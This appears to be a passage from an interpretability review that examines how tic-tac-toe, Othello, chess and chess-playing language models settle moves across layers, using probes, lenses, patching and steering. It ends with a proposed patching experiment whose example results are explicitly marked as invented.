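The lens has to suit the earlier position too. At the line break in a couplet, the next token is the first word of the new line, so a lens that predicts only the next token is suited to finding "Prepared", not the planned word "fight". On Gurnee and colleagues' rhyming prompts, the tuned lens found almost none of the planned words, while the J-lens, which also covers later tokens, found far more. For a board game, a probe trained directly on the chosen square would avoid this problem if the experimenter applied it at every position after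 the board description.

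## Tic-tac-toe and Othello: where the move is settled and how it is written

In a board game, unlike in translation, a model has to work out its answer from the state of the board. Nagar and Tan concluded that a small language model settles on its tic-tac-toe move in a late layer. But they patched only one position in the text, so their experiments don't rule out an earlier choice.

### Learning to play and learning to answer

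Nagar and Tan used three models that could already follow instructions: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They trained these models by reinforcement learning, which makes replies with higher rewards more likely. A reply had to contain some reasoning and then a move. It received equal rewards for following this template, for a legal move and for the best move, which Nagar and Tan had computed for every position in the game.

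To find out how much the template alone mattered, they also forced untrained models to use it. The table shows how often each model found the best move when the prompt described the board in words:

| Model | Untrained, template forced | Trained on best moves only | Trained on legal moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4% | 34.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0% | 10.4% | 27.3% |

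With the template forced, the untrained models scored 0.4 to 8.0 percent, compared with 27 to 76 percent after both stages of training. Learning the template therefore can't explain most of the improvement. (Llama barely improved without the first stage.)

But this control fixes only the layout of the reply, and the models also had to learn the move code (1 to 9 for X, 10 to 18 for O). When asked for any legal move, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B gave one only 12 percent of the time. A player choosing legal moves at random would find the best move 39 percent of the time even with five or more squares free. So part of the improvement may come from learning how to write a move rather than how to choose one.

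With at least five squares free, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B found the best move 64 percent of the time, which closes about 40 percent of the gap between random legal play and perfect play. Its overall accuracy fell from 76 to 50 percent when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it.

### What probes find in the middle layers

Nagar and Tan trained linear probes to read several properties of the board from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen board with the property above a randomly chosen board without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

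The probes scored 1.00 for whose turn it is and for the stage of the game (early, middle or late), both before and after training. For the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat the player must block, they scored only 0.69 before training and 0.68 after. A more flexible probe reached 0.75 at most. A separate test measured whether the states for rotated or mirrored versions of a board resemble each other more than the states for unrelated boards at the same stage. The score was 0.70, and training didn't improve it.

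These results are weak evidence against an early choice, because no probe tested for the best square itself. A model could represent square 9 as the best move without having a general feature for "guaranteed win". The probes also read the last token of the prompt, before the reasoning that the template calls for, so the model may not have started searching for a move yet.

To compare layers, Nagar and Tan flattened the states into a two-dimensional map and measured how well each property separates the boards along its main axis. Their statistic, $F$, compares the variation between groups of boards with the variation within each group. After training, the values for five of the layers were:

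| Property | Layer 4 (depth 0.14) | Layer 12 (0.43) | Layer 16 (0.57) | Layer 18 (0.64) | Layer 24 (0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn | 270 | 316 | 95 | 5,379 | 5,484 |
| Stage of the game | 1,151 | 2,330 | 358 | 284 | 400 |
| Strategic situation | 123 | 194 | 69 | 86 | 126 |

The turn becomes much more prominent in late layers. This would fit a late formatting stage, because the turn determines whether the model writes the bottom-right square as "9" or "18", but the turn also affects which square is best.

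A steering experiment doesn't support the formatting explanation either. Nagar and Tan took the average difference between the model's internal states with X to move and with O to move, and added multiples of it at each of six layers. The model never switched from one player's range of numbers to the other's, so this difference alone evidently doesn't control which numbers the model writes. The steering was strong enough to have an effect, since random changes of the same size could disrupt the output.

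### Patching one hundred pairs of boards

For the main causal test, Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the location of one opposing piece. The same player is to move on both boards, and each board has a single best move, which is different for the two boards. They ran the model on one board, the receiver, and replaced its state at the answer position with the state from the other board, the donor.

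Without a patch, the model played the receiver's best move in 72 of 100 cases and the donor's in 10. With a patch at layer 25 of 28 (depth 0.89), it played the donor's best move in 66. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 (0.46, 0.61 and 0.75) left its behaviour unchanged. On this evidence, Nagar and Tan place the decision in the late layers.

The successful patch at layer 25 is weak evidence for that because the state may already have held a finished output, which is a problem with late patches generally. Both boards in a pair also number their squares the same way, so the result doesn't show whether the patch transferred the square or its number.

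A control with an unrelated donor board gave only 12 of 100. The main text describes these as cases where the prediction changed, while the appendix describes them as cases where the unrelated board's own move appeared. Either result would be surprising if the state at layer 25 held a finished move, because an unrelated board's state should then produce that board's move fairly reliably. To explain the low figure, the last three layers would have to reject many of these moves, for example because the square is already taken on the receiver board.

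The simplest explanation is that 12 is the number of times the model played the *paired* donor's best move. A state from another board should lead to that move only by chance, about as often as the 10 times without a patch. Nagar and Tan also compare the 12 with the 66, which makes sense if both are counts of the same outcome. The control would then rule out general disruption as the cause of the 66, but not the copying of a finished output.

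Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the answer. If the answer position already held the chosen move at layer 21 and the remaining layers only wrote it out, the patch there should have changed the answer. The state at that position therefore doesn't seem to determine the move up to a depth of 0.75. This counts against claim 4 at the answer position, though the move could be present there without the later layers using it.

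The model may still have chosen its move earlier in the text. According to the appendix, each patch changed one position at one layer and left everything else from the receiver in place. Later layers could therefore have reread the receiver's board and overwritten the patched state, or retrieved a choice the model had made at the end of the board description. In the multiple-choice experiments, patches at the answer position also had no effect until late layers, even though probes in other models found the choice at earlier tokens by the middle layers. Patching the board description tokens would help locate an earlier choice.

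The appendix doesn't specify whether the model had written any reasoning before the patched position. The pseudocode that the appendix refers to takes the move directly from the scores after the prompt, which suggests that there was no written reasoning.

If the model had already named its move in written reasoning, a switch between layers 21 and 25 would show where it formats the move rather than where it chooses it. In one sample reply, the model reasons that Player 2 should play in (1,2), counting rows and columns from zero, and that square is 15 for O in the move code. After such a sentence, the model only has to turn the coordinate into a number at the answer position. However, the written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how the model chooses. In another reply, the model miscounted both the O pieces and the empty squares and still played an optimal move.

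### Legal moves in Othello-GPT

The evidence on how predictions develop across layers is more detailed for Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a straight line. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters. The model learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play, with each move written as one token.

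*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model first updates an internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Readings at each layer show that the shift from board to moves is gradual. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) applied the unembedding after every layer and counted how often the top move was illegal. The rate fell from 21.5 percent after layer 1 to 11.2 percent after layer 3, 4.9 percent after layer 5 and 0.1 percent after layer 8.

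Their linear probes for the board labelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Over the same layers, the probes' accuracy rose from 90.9 percent at the first point measured to a peak of 99.6 percent near the end of the model. The board and the legal moves thus become clearer together, as the gradual refinement view predicts.

In the second half of a game, from about move 30, the order often reversed, and the lens had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probes had all 64 squares right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model uses simpler rules at this stage, when more of the empty squares are legal moves. But the model still uses its internal board. When they changed that board in late positions, the model's predictions mostly followed, with an average of 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the change. The model may therefore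 compute legal moves in two ways in parallel.

Othello-GPT can't show when a model chooses a move, because all legal moves are equally likely in its training games and the correct output gives each of them the same probability. Each square also has only one token, so these readings can't distinguish the square from the token that names it.

### One model, several rule sets

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied both the rules and the names of the squares. They trained models the size of Othello-GPT from scratch, some on one game and others on an equal mixture of two. In a variant called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed row. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards in Classic Othello and NoMidFlip, and a model trained on both has to infer from the moves which game it is playing.

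A model trained on both games represented their boards in nearly the same directions. From layer 5 onwards (depth 0.63), probes could reliably read which game was more likely. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the model's state towards NoMidFlip at layer 5, the model gave more probability to moves that fit NoMidFlip's rules. The same push had little effect at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8. The weak effect in the last three layers suggests that the model had already applied the rules by then, since a change that late would otherwise probably affect the output.

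Finding a legal move depends on which rules apply, so this isn't an early choice of move. The layers where steering works also depend on the games. In another variant, DelFlank, moves delete enclosed discs instead of flipping them, and its games soon become easy to tell from Classic ones. For a mixture of Classic and DelFlank games, steering worked at layers 2 and 3 but not at layer 5.

### The same game with different names

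The Iago variant is closer to the question of format. It keeps the rules of Classic Othello but reassigns the move tokens. Each move token still stands for exactly one square, but generally not the same square as in Classic. Chawla and colleagues also describe the two input vocabularies as disjoint, but their models have only 66 tokens: 64 for the squares, one for skipping a turn and one for padding. The two games must therefore use the same tokens with different meanings.

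In a model trained on both games, the probe directions for the same square had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. After a rotation fitted to align the two sets of directions, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learns an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens.

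However, two separate copies of the board would give the same result. Suppose the state has four coordinates, with the Classic board in the first two and the Iago board in the last two. They share no direction, so their similarity is 0. A rotation that swaps the two pairs of coordinates makes them match perfectly, even though the model never uses a common board.

The original directions needed a rotation to match. They should have matched without one if the middle layers held one board for both games and the last layers only supplied the names. Iago therefore supports the late-formatting hypothesis less than the word "abstract" suggests.

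Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, found conditions under which a model does use a common board. They trained models on the same Othello games written in two sets of move tokens. A probe trained on one set labelled 53 percent of squares correctly in the other when the sets had no tokens in common, and 97 percent when two moves had the same token in both sets. Languages and notations often share some tokens with the same meaning, such as digits and names. A large language model may therefore be more likely to develop a common representation than the model trained on Classic and Iago, where a shared token usually stands for a different square in each.

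### Rotating the whole state

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether a rotation could make the model change notation. They recorded its states on the same games written in Classic and Iago tokens, and fitted a single rotation across all layers and positions:

$$\Omega=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\sum_i\big\|R\,h_i^{\mathrm{Classic}}-h_i^{\mathrm{Iago}}\big\|^2$$

They then gave the model new games in Classic tokens, applied $\Omega$ at one layer and checked whether it predicted the legal moves in Iago tokens. If $P$ is the right distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ a uniform guess, the score is

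$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. Without the rotation, the model scored −2.9 because it confidently gave Classic tokens. When the rotation was applied at any single layer from 1 to 7, the model scored close to 1 throughout the game. When it was applied at layer 8, the score was high for the first prediction but fell as the game went on.

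Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to what follows the rotation. After a rotation at any layer from 1 to 7, at least one more layer can process the rotated state as an Iago position. Only the unembedding follows layer 8, so a rotation there just relabels the output. They argue that relabeling is enough for the first prediction, which is close to translating one token, but can't correct a longer computation already carried out in Classic terms.

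That can't be the whole explanation, because the final state predicts Classic tokens almost perfectly. Every legal move has a counterpart in Iago, so swapping the names in the output would give equally good predictions in Iago. The rotation probably fails to make that swap accurately. A likely reason, which Chawla and colleagues mention, is that late layers are more specialised, so a rotation fitted to all layers at once suits them less well. A rotation fitted only to layer 8 would test this.

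The success at layer 7 doesn't show that the model names squares only in its last layer. The rotation acts on the whole state, including any move tokens it already encodes. If layer 7 already held the Classic token for a square, the rotation could turn it into the Iago token for the same square. The result would look the same as if layer 7 held only the square and layer 8 added the name.

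## Chess: moves found in middle layers and changed in late ones

In the tic-tac-toe models and Othello-GPT, a late change could affect either the chosen square or the token that names it. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, largely removes this ambiguity. Its neural network is a transformer but not a language model. It receives the board as 64 tokens, one per square, and its output head scores every legal move, identified by the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. Because the network outputs move scores and no text, it has almost nothing to format, so a late layer that changes the highest-scoring move changes the content of the answer.

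In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied a version of this network with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. The engine normally combines the network with a search through possible continuations, but most of their experiments use the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass.

### Playing strength at each layer

The ordinary logit lens doesn't work on Leela, because the network normalises its state after every attention and feed-forward block. Passing a middle-layer state straight to the output head would skip all the later normalisations. Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the state through the remaining layers with every block's output set to zero, so that only the normalisations still change it. In a typical language model, this procedure gives exactly the logit lens.

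This lens also reads all 64 squares at once, as the output head does. An experimenter studying a language model can easily miss a choice held at another token position, but this lens can't miss a choice for that reason.

The researchers measured the quality of the intermediate readings by having them play chess against each other, always choosing the top-ranked move. Results are in Elo, the usual rating scale for chess players. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 5 is the sixth of 15.

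| Reading after | Depth | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 0.07 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 0.40 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 0.80 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 0.87 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 0.93 | 1670 |
| Full network | 1 | 2268 |

Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. The reading after layer 11 should therefore score about 67 percent against the reading after layer 5, and the full network about 99.9 percent against the reading after layer 11. The six layers from 6 to 11 add only 124 points, while the last three add 1,151, which is 60 percent of the whole gain.

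The order of the moves changes late too. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings by counting the pairs of moves that they put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 10,000 positions, the correlation with the final ranking was negative in early layers, stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply from about layer 12. Leaving out moves that did not reach the top five at any layer made almost no difference, so changes in the order of low-ranked moves don't explain the low correlations.

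The entropy of the move probabilities stayed roughly constant. In most positions the network reordered its moves near the end, though in a minority the early readings were already close to the final one. If the late layers were mainly sharpening a choice made in the middle layers, the entropy should have fallen and the ranking should have stayed much the same.

### A mate in two

One puzzle shows how unsteady the intermediate choices can be. Black, to move, can force checkmate by giving up a knight on g3 with check. White's h-pawn captures the knight, which opens the h-file, and a black rook gives mate from h6. The table gives the probability of three first moves:

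| Reading after | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6.5% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 15.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
| Layer 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Full network | 87.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Queen moves lead at the input, and captures rank highest in the early layers. The correct move takes the lead at layer 6 but falls behind at layer 9 to a queen check that loses the queen. It leads again at layer 11, falls behind a rook move at layer 12, and then retakes the lead and keeps it. The onset layer therefore depends heavily on whether onset means the first time the correct move leads, at a depth of 0.47, or the point from which it stays in the lead, at 0.93.

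The model does not seem to settle on giving check here and then choose between checks. The knight and queen moves, which are both checks, together have 68 percent of the probability at layer 9 and 73 percent at layer 10. Their share then drops to 31 percent at layer 12, and the model switches to a rook move that gives no check.

Another possible explanation is that the lens shows rook to h6 as a candidate first move because it is the second step of the right plan, giving mate after the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues instead suggest that the rook move is attractive in its own right, because it threatens the king along the h-file.

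The pattern differs in other puzzles. In one, the correct knight move had a probability of only 1.7 percent after layer 12 but 65 percent at the output. In others, the correct move was the most probable from the early layers on.

### Forgotten puzzles

The full network solved 88.6 percent of 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. For some of the puzzles it failed, the lens had shown the solution at an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles."

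Some of these early solutions could be luck. Each puzzle gives the lens many chances to show the correct move, and the solutions are often captures or checks, which the earlier layers tend to favour anyway. The main tests therefore used a separate, stricter selection, following criteria from Jenner and colleagues, who in 2024 found evidence that this network looks ahead. Each puzzle had to have a single best line that is hard to find without considering later moves. The full network also had to give every later move in the solution a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 45.6 percent of which end in checkmate.

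They then tested whether the network was still looking ahead in these puzzles. They used activation patching, making a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and copying the state of one square at a time from the changed board into a run on the original. In middle to late layers, patching the square where the player's *second* move would land had an unusually large effect on the odds of the correct first move. This effect faded after layer 11, as the information moved to the square where the first move lands. Solved puzzles showed the same pattern.

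One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry that information. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, and one of them links the two landing squares. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, setting this weight to zero changed the odds of the correct move more than setting all the others to zero together. In puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13, setting it to zero removed the move from first place 29.9 percent of the time. Look-ahead therefore contributes to the correct readings. In the remaining 70 percent, the move stayed first without this link, perhaps because of other heads or a general preference for forcing moves.

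Probes for the player's second move reached 79 percent accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90 percent on solved ones. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten ones.

In 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution was still in place after the last attention block, so only the last feed-forward block could have displaced it. Feed-forward blocks don't move information between positions, so the last one can only reweigh what each square's state already contains.

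In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network's second output head, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that supplies the network's training targets. On average, it put 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective favored that move over the mistake.

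### Steering against caution

In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. This suggests that the late layers apply a general preference for safe play. To measure it, Sandmann and colleagues took simple measures of a position from an older chess engine, such as how serious the opponent's threats are. With $c$ for the value of such a measure and $\pi_\ell(m)$ for the probability of move $m$ after layer $\ell$, the expected change is

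$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c_{\text{after }m}-c_{\text{before}}\big)$$

Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats. Late layers gave increasing weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

They then worked out which change to the state strengthens the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the state at layer 13 in the opposite direction. With this shift, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the strict selection. On the 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

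The 71.7 percent overstates how often the push uncovered a solution that the network had already found. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a network that gives less weight to threats should solve more of them even without an earlier solution. Among the general puzzles, the push solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten ones and 34.4 percent of those that the lens had not shown as solved at any layer. The difference between these rates is better evidence that an earlier solution helps.

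The last layer improves play overall, raising the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. The forgotten puzzles seem to be cases where a usually correct adjustment goes wrong, but they show that late layers can replace correct content. When language models reverse correct labels after false demonstrations, part of the reversal may be relabelling. That can't explain the changes in Leela, which has no labels to swap. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks, though the causal tests cover only one network.

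### Whether the lens understates the middle layers

The lens itself could partly explain the low ratings in the middle layers. Like the logit lens, it doesn't correct for drift in how layers represent information, so a middle layer that encoded a strong move differently from the final layer would get a low rating. Converting that encoding for the output head would be the closest thing in Leela to late formatting.

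Patching and probes reveal a planned second move, which the lens can't show as such because it only ranks moves for the current turn. The rating of 1117 after layer 11 is therefore a lower limit on what the state contains. A tuned lens could correct for changes in how layers encode information, but Sandmann and colleagues decided against one because its training penalises any disagreement with the final output, which would tend to hide the forgotten puzzles. A probe trained on the best move, with controls for what the probe could compute on its own, would be a better check.

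The same objection is weaker for the forgotten puzzles, where the lens shows a better move than the output, because a lens that misses information can't easily produce thousands of correct solutions. But the lens could still mislead if, for example, layer 13 always exaggerated the value of captures and the last layer always corrected for this. The reading at layer 13 would then be an unfinished sum, and a correct capture could rank first in it without the network ever having chosen that move and later rejected it.

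This worry can be partly tested, because some corrections are constants that the normalisations add in every position. Keeping these constants in the lens changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly the same. This test does not rule out corrections that depend on the position. In either case, the last layer helps to choose the move, which is inconsistent with the late-formatting hypothesis.

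### Skill changes the depth

The depth at which a chess network computes its move can also depend on the strength of the player it imitates. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an 8-layer network with 23 million parameters that predicts human moves. Like Leela, Maia-3 isn't a language model. It takes a player's Elo rating as an input, so an experimenter can change the level of play without changing its weights.

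Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. With $m_\ell$ for the total size of these changes in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece, or 7 to 11 percent of the network's depth. The point where the move's logit-lens score passes 75 percent of its final value also shifted later.

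Harder puzzles didn't produce larger shifts. The results for mates in one, two and three moves overlapped. Csordás and colleagues similarly found no shift to deeper layers for harder maths problems. The model's confidence doesn't explain the effect either, because blunders that became less likely at higher ratings also moved deeper.

The average covers every head that affects a move's score, so it doesn't identify the layer where the choice first appears. It does show that one network can process the same move in the same position at different depths. If language models behave similarly, which nobody has tested here, the measured depth could differ between a prompt asking for a grandmaster's move and one asking for a beginner's.

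### Chess moves in language models

A language model has to write its move, usually in several tokens. It may use standard notation, such as "Nf6" for a knight move to f6, or UCI, a computer notation that gives only the starting and landing squares, as in "g8f6".

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained the 40-layer Qwen3-14B to analyse chess positions and answer in UCI notation. At layer 28 (a depth of about 0.7), the J-lens recovered the upcoming piece roughly 94 percent of the time and the logit lens roughly 0 percent. Both were close to 100 percent by layers 34 to 38. An experimenter using only the logit lens would have concluded that the piece became recoverable several layers later than it did.

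This comparison used ordinary written chess reasoning, so the upcoming piece was a word in an explanation, such as "Knight", and not necessarily the piece the model was going to move. The paper gives no sample size for the comparison. The model's choice of move would also be a poor test of when good moves appear, because it matched the engine's top move only 9 percent of the time, about as often as random legal play.

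"Knight" could be the start of an exact answer rather than a coarse one, like "bottom" in "bottom right", since both "Nf6" and "Knight to f6" name the piece before the square. Kshirsagar tested only king, queen, knight, bishop and pawn ("rook" takes several tokens in this model). The study didn't try to read squares or whole moves, so it can't establish whether the model settles on the piece before the square.

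UCI notation would allow a better test, because "g8f6" doesn't name the piece. If "Knight" became readable just before the model wrote this move, word order in the answer couldn't explain why. The model might still have chosen the square g8 first and then identified the piece on it, so the experimenter would also need to check when g8 becomes readable.

The study mainly examined silent reasoning, in which the model passes through four extra positions before answering and receives its own last hidden state at each one instead of a written token. If the model chose a move there, the states should differ from board to board. The J-lens returned close to noise at these positions, and the states for different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They could still contain a small part specific to each board. But when Kshirsagar replaced all four states with the same fixed vector for every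 board, the model played legal moves 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent on the same 1,000 boards without the replacement. The model evidently doesn't need to choose a move at those positions to play a legal one.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, followed complete moves through the layers of two larger models. For 20 endgame puzzles, the study applied the output head at every layer and added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the correct UCI move:

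| Model | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −47.59 | −21.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −48.26 | −17.64 |

The rise looks large, but it may say little about chess. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If a move takes four tokens, a uniform guess over the vocabulary gives

$$4\ln\frac{1}{128{,}000}\approx-47.0$$

which is almost exactly the first-layer value. A model that knew only to write two squares, and picked both at random, would reach

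$$\ln\frac{1}{64\times 64}\approx-8.3$$

This is far better than the −21.46 at Llama's last layer. The model could therefore have made the whole improvement by learning the format of UCI moves and nothing about which move to play. Parfenova also warns that the rise may partly reflect better prediction of move syntax.

Another result from the same study suggests that much of the remaining shortfall is also due to form. On 200 puzzles, the log-probability Llama gave the correct move was on average only 2.14 below that of the highest-scoring candidate move. If the gap is similar on the 20 puzzles, even the highest-scoring candidate would have a log-probability of around −19, which would mean the model gave most of its probability to text other than these moves.

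An experimenter could separate chess from syntax by subtracting the scores of other legal moves in the same position from the correct move's score at every layer, since all these moves share the same notation. It would also help to choose positions that the model can solve. Llama ranked the correct move first among the candidates in only 28.5 percent of the puzzles, and when it ranks a wrong move first, the correct move's curve can't show when the model settled its answer.

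## A game experiment that separates the move from its format

Dumas and colleagues patched the content and the form of an answer together in translation, and Nagar and Tan patched a language model's choice of move in tic-tac-toe. A brief search found no study that combines the two, so this experiment is a proposal without results. It would change the best move and its notation at the same time, then test which of them a patch carries over.

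Two existing studies come close to this experiment. Nagar and Tan's move code has two numbers for each square, one for X and one for O, but the same player moves on both boards in each pair, so the notation never changes within a pair. Wiegreffe and colleagues varied both the position of the right option and its label, but in separate patches. These worked in Olmo 0724 from layers 24 and 29.

Patching between prompts that differ in both the right option's position and the label format should therefore, between those layers, produce an answer that is wrong for both prompts. Suppose the right option is second and labelled "2" in one prompt, and first and labelled "A" in the other. Copying the state at layer 26 from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer "B".

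### Boards, names and model

Here is a prompt that could supply the state for a patch:

> Tic-tac-toe. X holds middle left and bottom middle. O holds top left and bottom right. X to move. Squares 1 to 9 run left to right, top to bottom. Best square:

O threatens to complete a diagonal through the centre, so X has to play square 5. In the prompt that receives the state, O holds top left and top middle instead, and the squares are labelled a to i in the same order. O threatens to complete the top row, so X has to play square 3, labelled "c" in this prompt. Every other move loses at once on both boards. Squares 3 and 5 are free on both, so either move is legal in either prompt.

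The prompts describe the boards in words, without using the names of the squares. The sentence that introduces those names comes after the board, so the states at the board tokens can't depend on whether the answer will be a digit or a letter.

"One best move" needs a strict definition. If X holds 1 and 5 and O holds 2 and 4, X wins at once by playing 9, but also wins by playing 3 or 7, because each creates two threats and O can block only one. Nagar and Tan's scoring favours faster wins, which makes 9 the only best move. But a model that represents "3" on such a board hasn't made a mistake, so boards where every other move leads to a worse result are safer.

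The harder requirement is a model that plays well without writing out its reasoning. Nagar and Tan trained their models to reason first, and even so the best of them found the right move on only 62 percent of boards with a single best move, compared with 87 percent of boards with several. A usable pair must also be solved in all four combinations of board and notation. If the errors were independent, a model with 62 percent accuracy would get all four right in only

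$$0.62^4\approx 15\%$$

of pairs. The pairs that remained would probably be the easiest ones.

An experimenter could use a larger open model or train a small one to answer immediately in both notations. Training may not be easy, because when Nagar and Tan tried to teach their models from example answers, the models ended up repeating the prompt. Training could also affect the result. In the Othello models of Hua and colleagues, a board probe transferred poorly between notations that shared no tokens, but labelled 82 percent of squares correctly when a single move had the same token in both. The shared wording of the boards should encourage a common representation here, but a model trained on digits and letters might still learn two separate ways of choosing a move. I would therefore run the experiment on at least one model without special training.

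### What to measure with a lens

A lens gives a first impression of each layer. Each of the 18 names must be a single token in the model's vocabulary, in the form that follows the colon. With $q_\ell$ for the lens's distribution at the answer position after layer $\ell$, let $S_\ell$ be the total probability of all 18 names. When the best square is 5, three shares are useful:

$$\mathrm{move}_\ell=\frac{q_\ell(\text{5})+q_\ell(\text{e})}{S_\ell}$$

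$$\mathrm{digits}_\ell=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{9}q_\ell(n)}{S_\ell}$$

$$\mathrm{legal}_\ell=\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{free squares}}\big(q_\ell(\text{digit of }k)+q_\ell(\text{letter of }k)\big)}{S_\ell}$$

The first measure adds up the weight on the right move in both notations, so it can rise before the model has settled on a notation. The second tracks the form of the answer, regardless of which square is best. The third tracks whether the model has ruled out the occupied squares.

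Suppose that in a digit prompt the right move is called "5" or "e", and the lens gives 6 percent to "5" and 2 percent to "e". It gives 10 percent to the other digits combined, 2 percent to the other letters combined, and the remaining 80 percent to unrelated tokens. The 18 names then have 20 percent in total. The right move's share of that total is 40 percent (8 of 20), and the digits' share is 80 percent (16 of 20). If the lens had no information about the board, the right move's share would be about 11 percent, since there are nine squares.

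If the model settles the format late, the move share should rise while the digit share is still near one half. If it settles the format first, the digit share should approach 1 while the move share stays near one ninth. The legal share could also rise to 1 while the five free squares still have equal weight, which would mean the model had used the board to exclude moves but had not yet chosen one.

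These shares are unreliable when $S_\ell$ is tiny, because they then compare tokens that are all very unlikely under the lens, so it is important to report $S_\ell$ too. The lens may also favor the letters "a" and "i" because they are common English words. Subtracting each token's average score over all boards at the same layer removes any constant preference for them. Even then, a lens can miss a move whose internal representation differs from its output token, so the patches should be treated as stronger evidence than the curves.

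### The crossed patch

The prompt that supplies the state is the donor, and the one that receives it is the recipient. The donor's answer is "5" and the recipient's is "c". After each layer in turn, the experimenter copies the donor's state at the colon into the recipient's run and lets the remaining layers finish. Four answers are informative:

| Answer after the patch | Square | Notation |
|---|---|---|
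| "c" | recipient's | recipient's |
| "e" | donor's | recipient's |
| "3" | recipient's | donor's |
| "5" | donor's | donor's |

In the notation $t=g(c,s)$, "e" means that the patch changed the content $c$ but not the surface form $s$, and "3" means the reverse.

The accounts predict different sequences as the patch moves to later layers:

- If the model settles the move first and formats it late, the answers should go from "c" to "e" to "5".
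- If the form comes first, they should go from "c" to "3" to "5".
- If the model settles both together in late layers, they should go straight from "c" to "5".

On the gradual refinement view, "e" and "3" might both appear over the same wide range of layers, depending on which part of the state was further refined on a given board.

Any patch at the answer position guarantees the first and last answers. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a patching study of logic problems, leaves out the final block for this reason. The results from the middle layers show which account fits.

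The following table shows what evidence for late formatting might look like in a 32-layer model. All the figures are invented.

| Patch after layer | "c" | "e" | "3" | "5" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 12 | 82% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 20 | 9% | 76% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 24 | 4% | 51% | 2% | 38% | 5% |
| 28 | 1% | 6% | 2% | 88% | 3% |
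| 32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

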